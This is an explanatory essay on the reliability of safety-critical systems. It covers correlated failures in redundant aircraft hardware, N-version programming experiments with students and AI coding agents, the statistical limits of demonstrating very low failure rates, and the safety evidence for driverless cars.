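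Regulators can disagree about what counts as separate. The American and European authorities had identically worded rules on separating the 747-400's redundant wiring, but the Europeans interpreted theirs more strictly and made Boeing redesign the wiring late in certification.

Downer accepts that redundancy makes aircraft safer but criticizes the precision of the figures, which he calls "largely performative", meaning that they satisfy a public expectation that engineers can measure safety. He also points out that manufacturers can avoid part of the problem by having the pilot choose between redundant units, because regulators assess crews separately from aircraft. An autonomous vehicle has no pilot to do this, so its maker has to show that the switching logic works.

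His argument is strongest for extreme targets. A company can measure a β of a few per cent if its channels fail fairly often, as in the example of 100,000 braking demands. But suppose two flight computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the target allows the loss of both only once in a billion hours. Even if independent failures never coincided, β would have to be below 0.01 per cent. That is a fiftieth of the lowest value on the IEC checklist, and no fleet's records could confirm it before the aircraft enters service.

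### How engineers look for shared causes

Engineers can reply that they don't simply assume independence. They search for whatever could undermine it and change the design when they find something. Aircraft makers use three main methods:

- **Zonal analysis** examines each part of the aircraft for neighbours that could harm one another, such as a hydraulic pipe that could leak onto the connectors of two computers.
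- **Particular risks analysis** starts from an event such as a fire, a burst tyre or a bird strike, and traces everything it could damage.
- **Common-mode analysis** goes through the fault tree and checks every place where the calculation multiplies probabilities.

In the braking fault tree, for example, the analyst lists what controllers A and B share, which might include their software, cooling fan, chip supplier and mechanic. For each item, the designer can remove the link, show that it cannot disable both controllers, or add it to the tree as a separate event, like the shared power supply.

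Physical separation removes many of the links that these methods find. In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart, and its fragments cut all three hydraulic systems that moved the control surfaces. Each system had its own pumps and fluid, but the pipes of all three ran through the tail, within reach of the fragments. Designers now route redundant pipes and cables apart, and add shields or shut-off valves where that isn't possible. Separation also helps in maintenance. On a Lockheed L-1011, the same staff refitted the oil lines of all three engines without the seals that prevent leaks, and several engines failed in flight. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft on long ocean routes must assign different people to each engine when both need the same job.

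Using different kinds of parts can protect against shared causes of failure that physical separation doesn't prevent. An aircraft can measure its height by air pressure, radar and satellite navigation, and few conditions disrupt all three. Fog that blinds a car's camera has little effect on its radar. Downer grants that different designs do better than identical ones in experiments, though worse than full independence would predict. The same is true of separately written programs, because different programmers can make the same mistakes.

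The last part of the reply is that airliners in service have generally proved about as safe as regulators predicted. Downer agrees that this is good evidence, but he attributes this record mainly to regulators requiring each new aircraft to resemble earlier ones whose weaknesses are known, and only slightly to the calculations.

A service record can still miss a rare combination. The A330 and its sister type, the A340, had flown more than 28 million hours before the Qantas accident without any known case of the spikes causing a pitch-down. A service record also applies only to the parts of a design that haven't changed. The 737 had flown for half a century before Boeing added MCAS, and the A320 for more than three decades before the L104 update. Driverless cars have a much shorter record and receive new software far more often, so mistaken assumptions about independence in their makers' calculations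 are less likely to be discovered before an accident.

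## Do separately written programs fail independently?

Both of Ariane 5's measuring units shut down at once because they ran the same program. In 1977, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis had proposed N-version programming as a way to avoid this kind of failure. Several teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting one another. The programs run side by side on the same inputs, and a voter outputs the majority answer.

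Proponents of using separately written programs expected that teams working separately would rarely make mistakes that give the same wrong answer on the same input. Engineers who calculated the benefit generally went further and assumed that the programs fail independently. Under that assumption, if three programs each fail on one input in 1,000, the majority would be wrong on about three inputs in a million.

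Supporters hoped such a large gain would let them spend less on testing each version. Knight and Leveson report in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* that someone suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists. Before their experiment, nobody had properly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In two earlier experiments, researchers had assumed that an answer was correct whenever the programs agreed, so they could have missed any mistake the programs shared.

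### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, published their test in 1986. They gave one specification to 27 students, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine, and each student wrote a program for an anti-missile system. The program had to check simulated radar readings against 15 conditions, such as whether a group of points would fit inside a circle of a given radius, and then decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produced 241 true-or-false results, and the run counted as a failure if any of them was wrong.

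The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Every program got a different set so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. They estimated that a million such inputs corresponded to about 20 years of real use.

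Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average failure rate was 0.07 per cent, and the worst program failed on just under 1 per cent of the inputs.

Independent programs will sometimes fail on the same input by chance, so the experimenters calculated how often that should happen. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, the probability that none of the 27 fails on a given input is

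P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − p₂₇),

and the probability that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + ⋯ + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)].

The remainder, 1 − P₀ − P₁, is the probability that two or more programs fail on the same input. With the measured failure rates, this comes to about 126 inputs in a million, but the actual number was 1,255.

| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
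|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

The standard deviation of the expected count is about 11, so the result was 100 standard deviations too high. An excess of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence.

Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs, so students having the same teachers may not be the only reason for the coincidences. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have coincided on about two inputs, but the two programs failed together on 325.

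Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs and estimated that about half involved two or more programs. One of these shared faults was in checking whether three points lie in a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 180 degrees, or if it is zero because the chosen point is at one end of the line. More than one student forgot one of these cases. One program failed 231 times as a result, and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first failed too.

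Clearer instructions would not have prevented this mistake, because the specification was not at fault. Even the student with the most real-time programming experience, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several mistakes that others also made.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem. The programs had only 327 to 1,004 lines, so the experiment could not cover mistakes in how the parts of a large system fit together.

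### The dispute over the result

Avižienis and three of his former students criticised the experiment for years. They argued that it tested a casual classroom exercise rather than N-version programming. In *Software Fault Tolerance*, Avižienis (1990) describes the method as a disciplined process, with rules for isolating the teams, protocols for communication and explicit requirements for diversity.

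In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed the published definition of the method and isolated their programmers in the same way. Their programs also failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates were available. They pointed out that Avižienis's "fundamental conjecture" was only that shared errors would have a "low probability". Nobody could test that claim without a number, so they had tested independence instead.

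The critics cited an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which six teams wrote flight-control software in six languages. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that this compared mistakes in the code, whereas a voter is affected by failures on the same input. In their own experiment, many coincident failures came from mistakes that looked unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed detailed algorithms, which left the programs less room to differ.

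Another disagreement was about what counts as a failure. If two of three programs give different wrong answers, no wrong answer has a majority, and the system can detect the problem. Knight and Leveson counted this as a failure because the system had not produced the answer it should. Whether it should count depends on what the system controls. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs in the Gothenburg area and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed, so two different wrong answers would still have been safe, but an aircraft in flight needs a correct command. The definition made no difference in this experiment, because voting separately on each of the 241 results gave the same figures.

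The most persuasive evidence against the critics came from a NASA experiment with 20 programs written at four universities, using a development method close to UCLA's. The group that analysed the results, which included one of the critics, John Kelly, also found that the programs did not fail independently. More disciplined development might still reduce the number of shared failures, but nobody had run a controlled comparison of development methods when Knight and Leveson wrote their reply.

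### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that programs can fail together even if their programmers have no contact, because some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others. Knight and Leveson's students supported this idea by giving surprisingly similar answers to a questionnaire about which parts of the task had given them the most trouble.

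Let θ(x) be the chance that a program fails on input x, if we pick the program at random from all those that teams might write. Two programs picked separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that the system will meet gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

Here E[θ] is the average failure rate of a single program, and Var(θ), the variance of θ, measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. A calculation that assumes independence includes only E[θ]², so it is correct only if every input is equally difficult.

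Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, with θ = 0.1, and no program fails on the rest. A single program then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of all inputs. Two programs both fail on 0.1² = 0.01 of the hard inputs, which is 10⁻⁴ of all inputs. That is a hundred times the rate of 0.001² = 10⁻⁶ expected if their failures were independent.

The difference arises because a failure shows that the input is hard. Each program has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing on an input we know nothing about, but once one has failed, the other has a 10 per cent chance of failing on the same input. The pair behaves like two hardware channels with a beta factor of 10 per cent, although neither team influenced the other.

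Voting still helps in this example. A majority vote among three programs fails on 2.8 per cent of the hard inputs, or 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ of all inputs, compared with 10⁻³ for one program. But that is more than 90 times the 3 × 10⁻⁶ expected if the programs failed independently. In an example with a wider range of difficulty, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that it would take 17 versions to reach a failure probability below 10⁻⁹, whereas a designer who assumed independence would think five were enough.

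Adding versions can also make a system less reliable. Voting makes failure more likely on an input that most teams would get wrong, just as it does with hardware units that fail more often than not. When a system meets a few such inputs among many easier ones, there can be a best number of versions, which was seven in one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples.

The model is more useful for explaining shared failures than for predicting them. To estimate θ for a new task, an engineer would need many programs for that task, but a real project has only a few. The formula also gives an average over all the pairs that teams might write, so a particular pair may do much better and might never fail together.

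### Using deliberately different methods

If different methods make different inputs hard, a project can gain by using more than one. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately work in different ways, for example with different programming languages or testing procedures. If one program comes from method A and the other from method B,

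P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, programs written by different methods could in theory fail together less often than if they failed independently.

Suppose, as before, that 1 per cent of inputs are hard for each method and that each program fails on a tenth of its hard inputs. If methods A and B have no hard inputs in common, a program from A and a program from B never fail together. If the methods share half of their hard inputs, the programs fail together at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is half the rate with a single method but still 50 times the independent rate. The joint failure rate is lower than the independent rate only if the methods share less than 1 per cent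 of their hard inputs.

Evidence for such complementary methods is thin. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data. They also report a negative correlation in another experiment, where researchers had planted the errors, but they call that case "rather a contrived one". They see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project.

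Using different methods to write the programs can still be worthwhile even if their failures are not independent. When either of two programs is enough, as when each can shut down a reactor, Littlewood and colleagues conclude that using two equally reliable methods should do better on average than using one method for both. But if one method produces much less reliable programs, the loss can outweigh the gain from diversity. No such general rule holds for majority voting among three programs, where mixing methods can even increase the failure rate.

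Keeping teams apart also restricts the communication between software and system engineers that helps them find mistakes in the requirements. Airbus used separately written programs in the A320, but Boeing decided against them for the 777 to avoid this restriction.

### Programs written by AI

AI has made it easy to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents, which can write, run and correct programs by themselves. They gave the original specification to 23 combinations of agent tool and model, using five tools in all. Each combination tried to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests.

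On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different languages did not eliminate joint failures. In each of the three languages, at least two programs failed together on 419 inputs.

The most common mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, these programs wrongly report that the points don't fit. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification,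 but this one looks more like a mistake in geometry, since the question is clear.

They then tested every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, with majority voting. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and 11,844 of the groups never failed. If the programs had failed independently, the average for a group would have been about

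3 × (387 × 10⁻⁶)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻⁷,

or fewer than one failure in a million inputs.

Hardly any group actually failed about 131 times. The published figures imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. The 5,406 groups (31 per cent) that contained at least two of those 18 programs failed on all 419 inputs, and nearly all the other groups never failed. For most groups, voting therefore either removed the shared mistake completely or did nothing about it.

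Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful, but the gain was modest. A program picked at random had a 56 per cent chance of never failing in the test, and a voting group of three had a 68 per cent chance. Using a program from OpenAI's Codex would have worked better than voting, because none of the 11 admitted Codex programs failed, but a developer could not have known that without the test results.

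*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of tasks. Twelve LLMs wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed a few basic tests and compared the failures of the rest. On ordinary inputs, about two-thirds of the pairs of programs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would explain. On extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed, the share was 72 per cent.

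They also measured the gain from voting as a fraction of the gain that independent failures would give. If single programs solve 80 per cent of problems, voting raises this to 84 per cent, and independent failures would raise it to 90 per cent, the fraction is 0.4. The measured fraction was 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five. When one model wrote all the programs in a group, it was only 0.27 for three and 0.24 for five. Mixing languages helped less than mixing models, and changing the prompt made little difference.

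Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. No combination of models was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which reached 0.98 alone. The most reliable pairing, which included GPT-OSS, reached 0.97.

Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts some of this overlap for any programmers, because some tests are harder than others. But difficulty alone does not explain why programs from the same model shared more failures than programs from different models. Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that particular models kept repeating the same faults. They also found that a shared mistake can be hard to recognise from test results. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, although most of them contained the same mistake.

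Newer models now outperform those in both experiments, so the failure rates may already be out of date. In the contest experiment, programs written by stronger models shared fewer failures with other models' programs, but programs written by the same strong model still tended to fail on the same inputs.

### What voting gains without independence

In experiments with both human and AI programmers, separately written programs did not fail independently, but voting still reduced failures on average. The table gives average failures per million inputs. The last column gives the highest figure expected if programs with that average failure rate failed independently.

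| Who wrote the programs | One program | Majority of three | Majority of three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students at two universities (27 programs) | 700 | 40 | 1.5 |
| Teams at four universities (20 programs) | 6,000 | 200 | 110 |
| AI coding agents (48 programs) | 387 | 131 | 0.45 |

The figures for the two university experiments come from Knight and Leveson's reply. Voting reduced failures about 18-fold in their own experiment and 30-fold in NASA's, but only threefold for the AI programs. The AI programs were individually more reliable than the students' programs, but groups of three AI programs failed about three times as often as groups of three student programs. This comparison is rough because the student and AI experiments generated their random inputs differently. One likely reason is that the students' mistakes were more varied. At most eight of their 27 programs failed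 on the same input, while 18 of the 48 AI programs failed together on hundreds of inputs.

These gains are useful to an engineer who wants fewer failures, although three programs cost more than one, and the same effort might have improved a single program more than voting did. Voting also protects against an unusually bad program. The worst AI program failed 10,469 times, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. Voting does not always improve reliability, since some of the students' groups of three were less reliable than some of their single programs.

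The gains from writing programs separately don't justify multiplying their failure rates in a safety calculation. As with paired flight computers, if only a very small share of failures were joint, the system would still exceed the aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates.

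Testing can miss shared mistakes too. Some engineers proposed checking programs by running two versions on many inputs and investigating only the inputs that produce different outputs. This saves work, but it can't reveal a mistake that makes both versions give the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson cite an experiment with eight programs in which extensive testing by other means was also unlikely to find the faults that caused coincident failures. They suggest that test designers may overlook the same cases as the programmers.

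They recommend that software engineers look for shared weaknesses and change the design to remove them, as hardware designers do. For the AI programs, this could achieve much more than adding versions. Eighteen of the programs have the same 419 failures, and using groups of five instead of three would only reduce the share of groups in which those 18 have a majority from 31 to 27 per cent. Correcting the mistake behind those failures, most likely the circle calculation, would leave fewer than 50 of the 17,296 groups of three with any failures.

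## Can a very small failure rate be demonstrated?

Engineers who find a shared mistake can correct it, but they still have to show that the failures they haven't found are rare enough. For a function whose loss would destroy an airliner, the limit is 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour. The most direct evidence would come from running the system for a long time and counting its failures.

### How long the test would take

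A tester who sees no failures in T hours can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below a limit λ if a system exactly at that limit would have had only a 5 per cent chance of getting through the test. By the earlier survival formula, this requires

exp(−λT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3/λ.

For a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the required test time T is about 3 × 10⁹ hours, or 340,000 years. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) shows that the multiplier is 4.6 instead of 3 for 99 per cent confidence. A single failure during the test raises the 95 per cent multiplier from 3 to 4.7.

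Running many copies at once doesn't shorten the test enough. The fleet of 2,000 aircraft in the earlier example would fly 120 million hours over its working life. Even if the system never failed in that time, the record would support an upper limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, 25 times too high.

Failure-free hours also count only if the tester detects every failure and the inputs occur exactly as often as they will in later use. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in the old application but sometimes occurs in the new one, the software will fail there despite millions of earlier failure-free hours. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors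 switched on a GPS jammer.

### Butler and Finelli's argument

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, examines the possible ways to demonstrate a very small failure rate and rejects each of them. It begins with plain testing. A system that just meets a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before it fails. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

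Butler and Finelli then considered reliability growth models. A program improves during testing as programmers correct the faults they find. A growth model fits a curve to that improvement and extends it to predict the reliability of the corrected program. Butler and Finelli fitted such a curve to each of six programs from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after one bug had been removed and on 0.08 per cent after six. To meet the target, flight-control software that handles ten inputs a second can fail on only about three inputs in 10¹⁵. According to the fitted curve, the program would reach that level after 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years. The times for the other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even for a slow system with one input a minute, tested at a thousand times its normal speed, finding the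 last bug that must be removed to meet the target would take between 19 and 66 years.

Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains why debugging brings diminishing returns. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less. In one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In a large set of IBM problem reports, about a third of the faults would each appear only once in about 5,000 years. A correction can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, and a reliability growth model includes no information about the latest correction.

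Separately written programs don't generally fail independently, so multiplying their modest failure rates doesn't demonstrate a very small failure rate for the whole system. With three programs and a majority vote, the rate at which two fail together must be below the system's limit, so measuring it takes as long as testing the whole system. Downer made the same argument about redundant hardware.

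Suppose each of the three programs fails once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, the probability of two or more failing in the same hour would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. But suppose a shared weakness makes them fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would have a 92 per cent chance of showing no joint failure. A tester who took the absence of joint failures as proof of independence would accept a system that fails over 300 times as often as she had calculated.

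Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can therefore disprove independent failure for programs that fail fairly often, but no feasible experiment can confirm it for extremely reliable ones. Butler and Finelli saw two unappealing options. Society could accept less demanding targets, or engineers could stop trying to establish such reliability by experiment.

By this argument, engineers could still build an extremely reliable system, but they are limited in what they can know about its reliability in advance. Some systems have turned out to be extremely reliable in service, as Littlewood points out, but nobody could have measured that reliability before they flew.

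### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion, also in 1993. They showed that a system that has run for t hours without a failure has only about an even chance of running for another t hours without one. This assumes that every failure rate seemed equally likely before the test. The probability of surviving a further s hours is then t/(t + s), which is one half when s equals t.

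By this rule, a flight computer with 1,000 failure-free hours has a 99 per cent chance of completing a ten-hour flight. It would need a billion failure-free hours to bring the chance of failure in the next hour down to 10⁻⁹. However, the rule does not account for careful design, and engineers usually have some reason to trust a system before they test it.

### Adding prior confidence

Bayesian methods can combine existing trust in a system with the test results, but they normally require the assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody has evidence that detailed. When a test produces few or no failures, assumptions the assessor made for mathematical convenience can determine the answer.

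Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing*, developed for driverless cars, the assessor states a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. She also sets a floor, because no car can be perfectly safe. Many distributions fit those statements, and she uses whichever gives the least confidence in the car. After n miles without a failure, her confidence that the rate is at most p is then

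θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

This least favourable distribution puts probability θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above p, where an unacceptable car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one.

Suppose a company wants 95 per cent confidence that its cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rate for American drivers in 2013. Its engineering goal is a rate 100 times lower.

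| Confidence before road testing that the cars meet the goal | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| Not used (classical statistics) | 275 million |

By the same formula, a company that started with 95 per cent confidence would not need to drive any miles. Regulators therefore have to examine the evidence behind θ at least as closely as the mileage. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from simulation, from the record of similar systems, or from verifying a simple safety subsystem that doesn't depend on machine learning.

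The method can't support any claim stricter than the goal, however many miles the cars drive. It also doesn't make the aviation target practical to demonstrate. An assessor who was 90 per cent confident that a system's failure rate was 10⁻¹¹ per hour or lower would still need about 750 million failure-free hours to be 95 per cent confident that it was 10⁻⁹ or lower.

When deaths occur, the conservative method can lose its advantage and require far more miles than an analysis that starts with all rates equally likely. To show a death rate 20 per cent below that of human drivers after 43 deaths, that analysis requires 6.4 billion miles, while the conservative method with θ at 90 per cent requires 79 billion. The conservative method requires more because its least favourable distribution now puts the 90 per cent at the floor, an almost zero death rate that 43 deaths make very implausible.

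### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that two channels fail independently, in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012). Their work grew out of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either a primary or a secondary system can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it may have none.

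Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails when the system needs it. Let p_B be the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect, meaning that its design would fail in at least one situation it might meet. Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The system can then fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, so

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

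The multiplication assumes that, for given values of p_A and p_B, A's failure on a particular demand is independent of whether B is imperfect. This is much easier to accept than the assumption that A and B fail independently. A hard demand makes both channels more likely to fail, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, but whether B has a flaw doesn't depend on the demand.

Assessors don't know the two values exactly, and their doubts about them may be linked. If A fails a test because its designers misunderstood what the system had to do, B's designers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby cover such doubts with a third number, C, the probability that some common problem defeats both channels:

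P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessors' average estimates.

Suppose channel A of a car's emergency braking system fails on one demand in 1,000, the chance that B is imperfect is 1 per cent, and C is 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby consider these values plausible for a well-designed system. The bound is about 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. Testers would need 150,000 demands without a failure to demonstrate that directly with 95 per cent confidence. They would need only 3,000 to demonstrate a limit of one in 1,000 for channel A alone.

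The product of 10⁻³ and 10⁻² is an average over two possibilities. There is a 99 per cent chance that B's design never fails and a 1 per cent chance that B gives no help, in which case the brakes fail once in 1,000 demands. If every car in a fleet has the same channel B, either the whole fleet has the protection or none of it does.

C limits how much further the designer can reduce the probability of failure. If P_A and P_B were both 10⁻⁴, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. British guidance for nuclear plants recommends that assessors claim a probability no lower than 10⁻⁵ for common-cause failures. An Airbus A340 flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 shows why such caution is needed. Two engines lost power because the fuel computer's commands never reached the pumps. A separate unit was monitoring the fuel level, but the warning computer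 was programmed to ignore its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed.

Mathematical proof doesn't reduce p_B to zero either. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood give the example of a method for checking that messages on a car's data network arrive on time. Its proof appeared in 1994, and manufacturers used the method in at least 20 million cars before researchers found it was flawed in 2007. Burns and Littlewood still think assessors could justify a p_B below 10⁻³ for missed deadlines in a simple channel. Pairing that channel with a main channel that misses a deadline once in 10,000 hours would give a bound of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the airliner limit.

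### Miles driven and deaths avoided

Road deaths are frequent enough that testing looks more promising for cars than for aircraft. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the same rule used for flight hours to driverless cars. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million, miles without a death.

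Showing that a fleet is slightly better than human drivers takes much more driving. If its true death rate is 20 per cent lower, the fleet must drive about 5 billion miles to show it, according to the RAND result that Zhao and colleagues use. Human drivers would cause about 54 deaths over that distance and the fleet about 43, a difference just large enough to rule out chance at the 95 per cent level. Kalra and Paddock concluded that the test fleets of the time would need tens or hundreds of years to drive the required distances, so test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before their release.

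Ten years later, Waymo has almost reached the lower figure. It reports more than 270 million driverless miles in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. Regardless of fault, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths, than human drivers would have had.

The comparison for serious crashes involves few crashes but a large difference. An earlier update, Waymo (2026), reported a 94 per cent reduction compared with human drivers over 220 million miles. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the difference as 45 crashes, which implies that Waymo had about three and human drivers would have had about 48. Allowing for chance, Waymo's long-run average over that distance could be as high as about nine. Even nine would be a reduction of roughly 80 per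 cent, provided the human benchmark is accurate.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker, because Waymo's category combines them with serious injuries. At the 2023 national rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, about 3.4 people would die in 270 million miles of human driving. A fleet that drove that far without a death would only just pass the 95 per cent test, which requires 240 million death-free miles at this rate. One death would raise the requirement to about 380 million miles. The national rate may also be the wrong comparison, because Waymo's human benchmarks are for surface streets, where the death rate may differ from that on rural roads and motorways.

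Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths. To estimate how many fewer, an analyst has to assume that a serious crash is as likely to kill when software is driving as when a person is. That may be wrong, because a driverless car might avoid most ordinary collisions but have a rare fault that is usually fatal, such as failing to recognise someone lying in the road.

The total mileage also does not show how many miles were driven in each set of conditions. If 1 per cent of Waymo's driving were in heavy rain, for example, the record would contain only 2.7 million miles of it. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. To account for differences in conditions, Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, lets the probability of a catastrophic failure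 per mile vary with road conditions.

The mileage also cannot verify the failure rates that designers set for individual functions. At an average of 30 miles per hour, 270 million miles is 9 million hours. If the brakes never failed in that time, the record would support an upper limit of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, which is about 30 times the 10⁻⁸ allowed in the earlier braking example.

### When the software changes

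These calculations treat all the miles as a test of one unchanging system, but companies update their software while the cars collect data. Littlewood recommends treating safety-critical software as a new program after every correction and counting only the failure-free operation since the latest one.

Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week, roughly Waymo's current rate, and receives new software every eight weeks. Each version covers 32 million miles, in which human drivers would cause about 0.4 deaths. A version twice as dangerous as human drivers would have a 45 per cent chance of causing no deaths before it was replaced.

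Discarding all the earlier miles may be too strict if the update is small. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the record can carry over. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. That is enough to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers, if the assessors were initially 90 per cent confident that it met its engineering goal. If they are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If they are 99 per cent sure, it needs 19 million miles without a death, and if they are 80 per cent sure, it needs 170 million. The last figure is higher than 69 million because the initial 90 per cent confidence applied only to the old version.

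A company needs evidence about each update as well as about the fleet. The A320 software update that Airbus withdrew in 2025 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a new version is no worse than the one it replaces. A fixed safety subsystem might keep the overall failure rate nearly constant across updates, but each update can also change which errors the subsystem has to catch.

### What a safety case adds

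When developers can't measure the failure rate they need, they can present a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides the main claim into narrower ones and gives evidence for each. For the two braking channels, the developer might offer test results for A, a proof of B's design and an analysis of what the channels share. A reviewer who doubts the proof can recalculate the bound. If the chance that B is imperfect is 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the bound rises from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

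The argument should also include the conditions under which its statistics hold. Ladkin and Littlewood require documents showing that the testers detected every failure and that the test conditions match the intended use. Evidence of a careful development process helps less than many standards imply. Littlewood accepts that good practice is necessary but finds no evidence that it guarantees a failure rate such as 10⁻⁹ per hour.

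A safety case can support a limited launch before there is enough evidence for a large one. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) provide the mathematics for this in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. The developer first claims only that an accident is unlikely during a short period of restricted operation, then uses that experience to support further operation. Waymo calls its later crash data "retrospective validation" and uses a different method to judge whether its cars are ready to operate.

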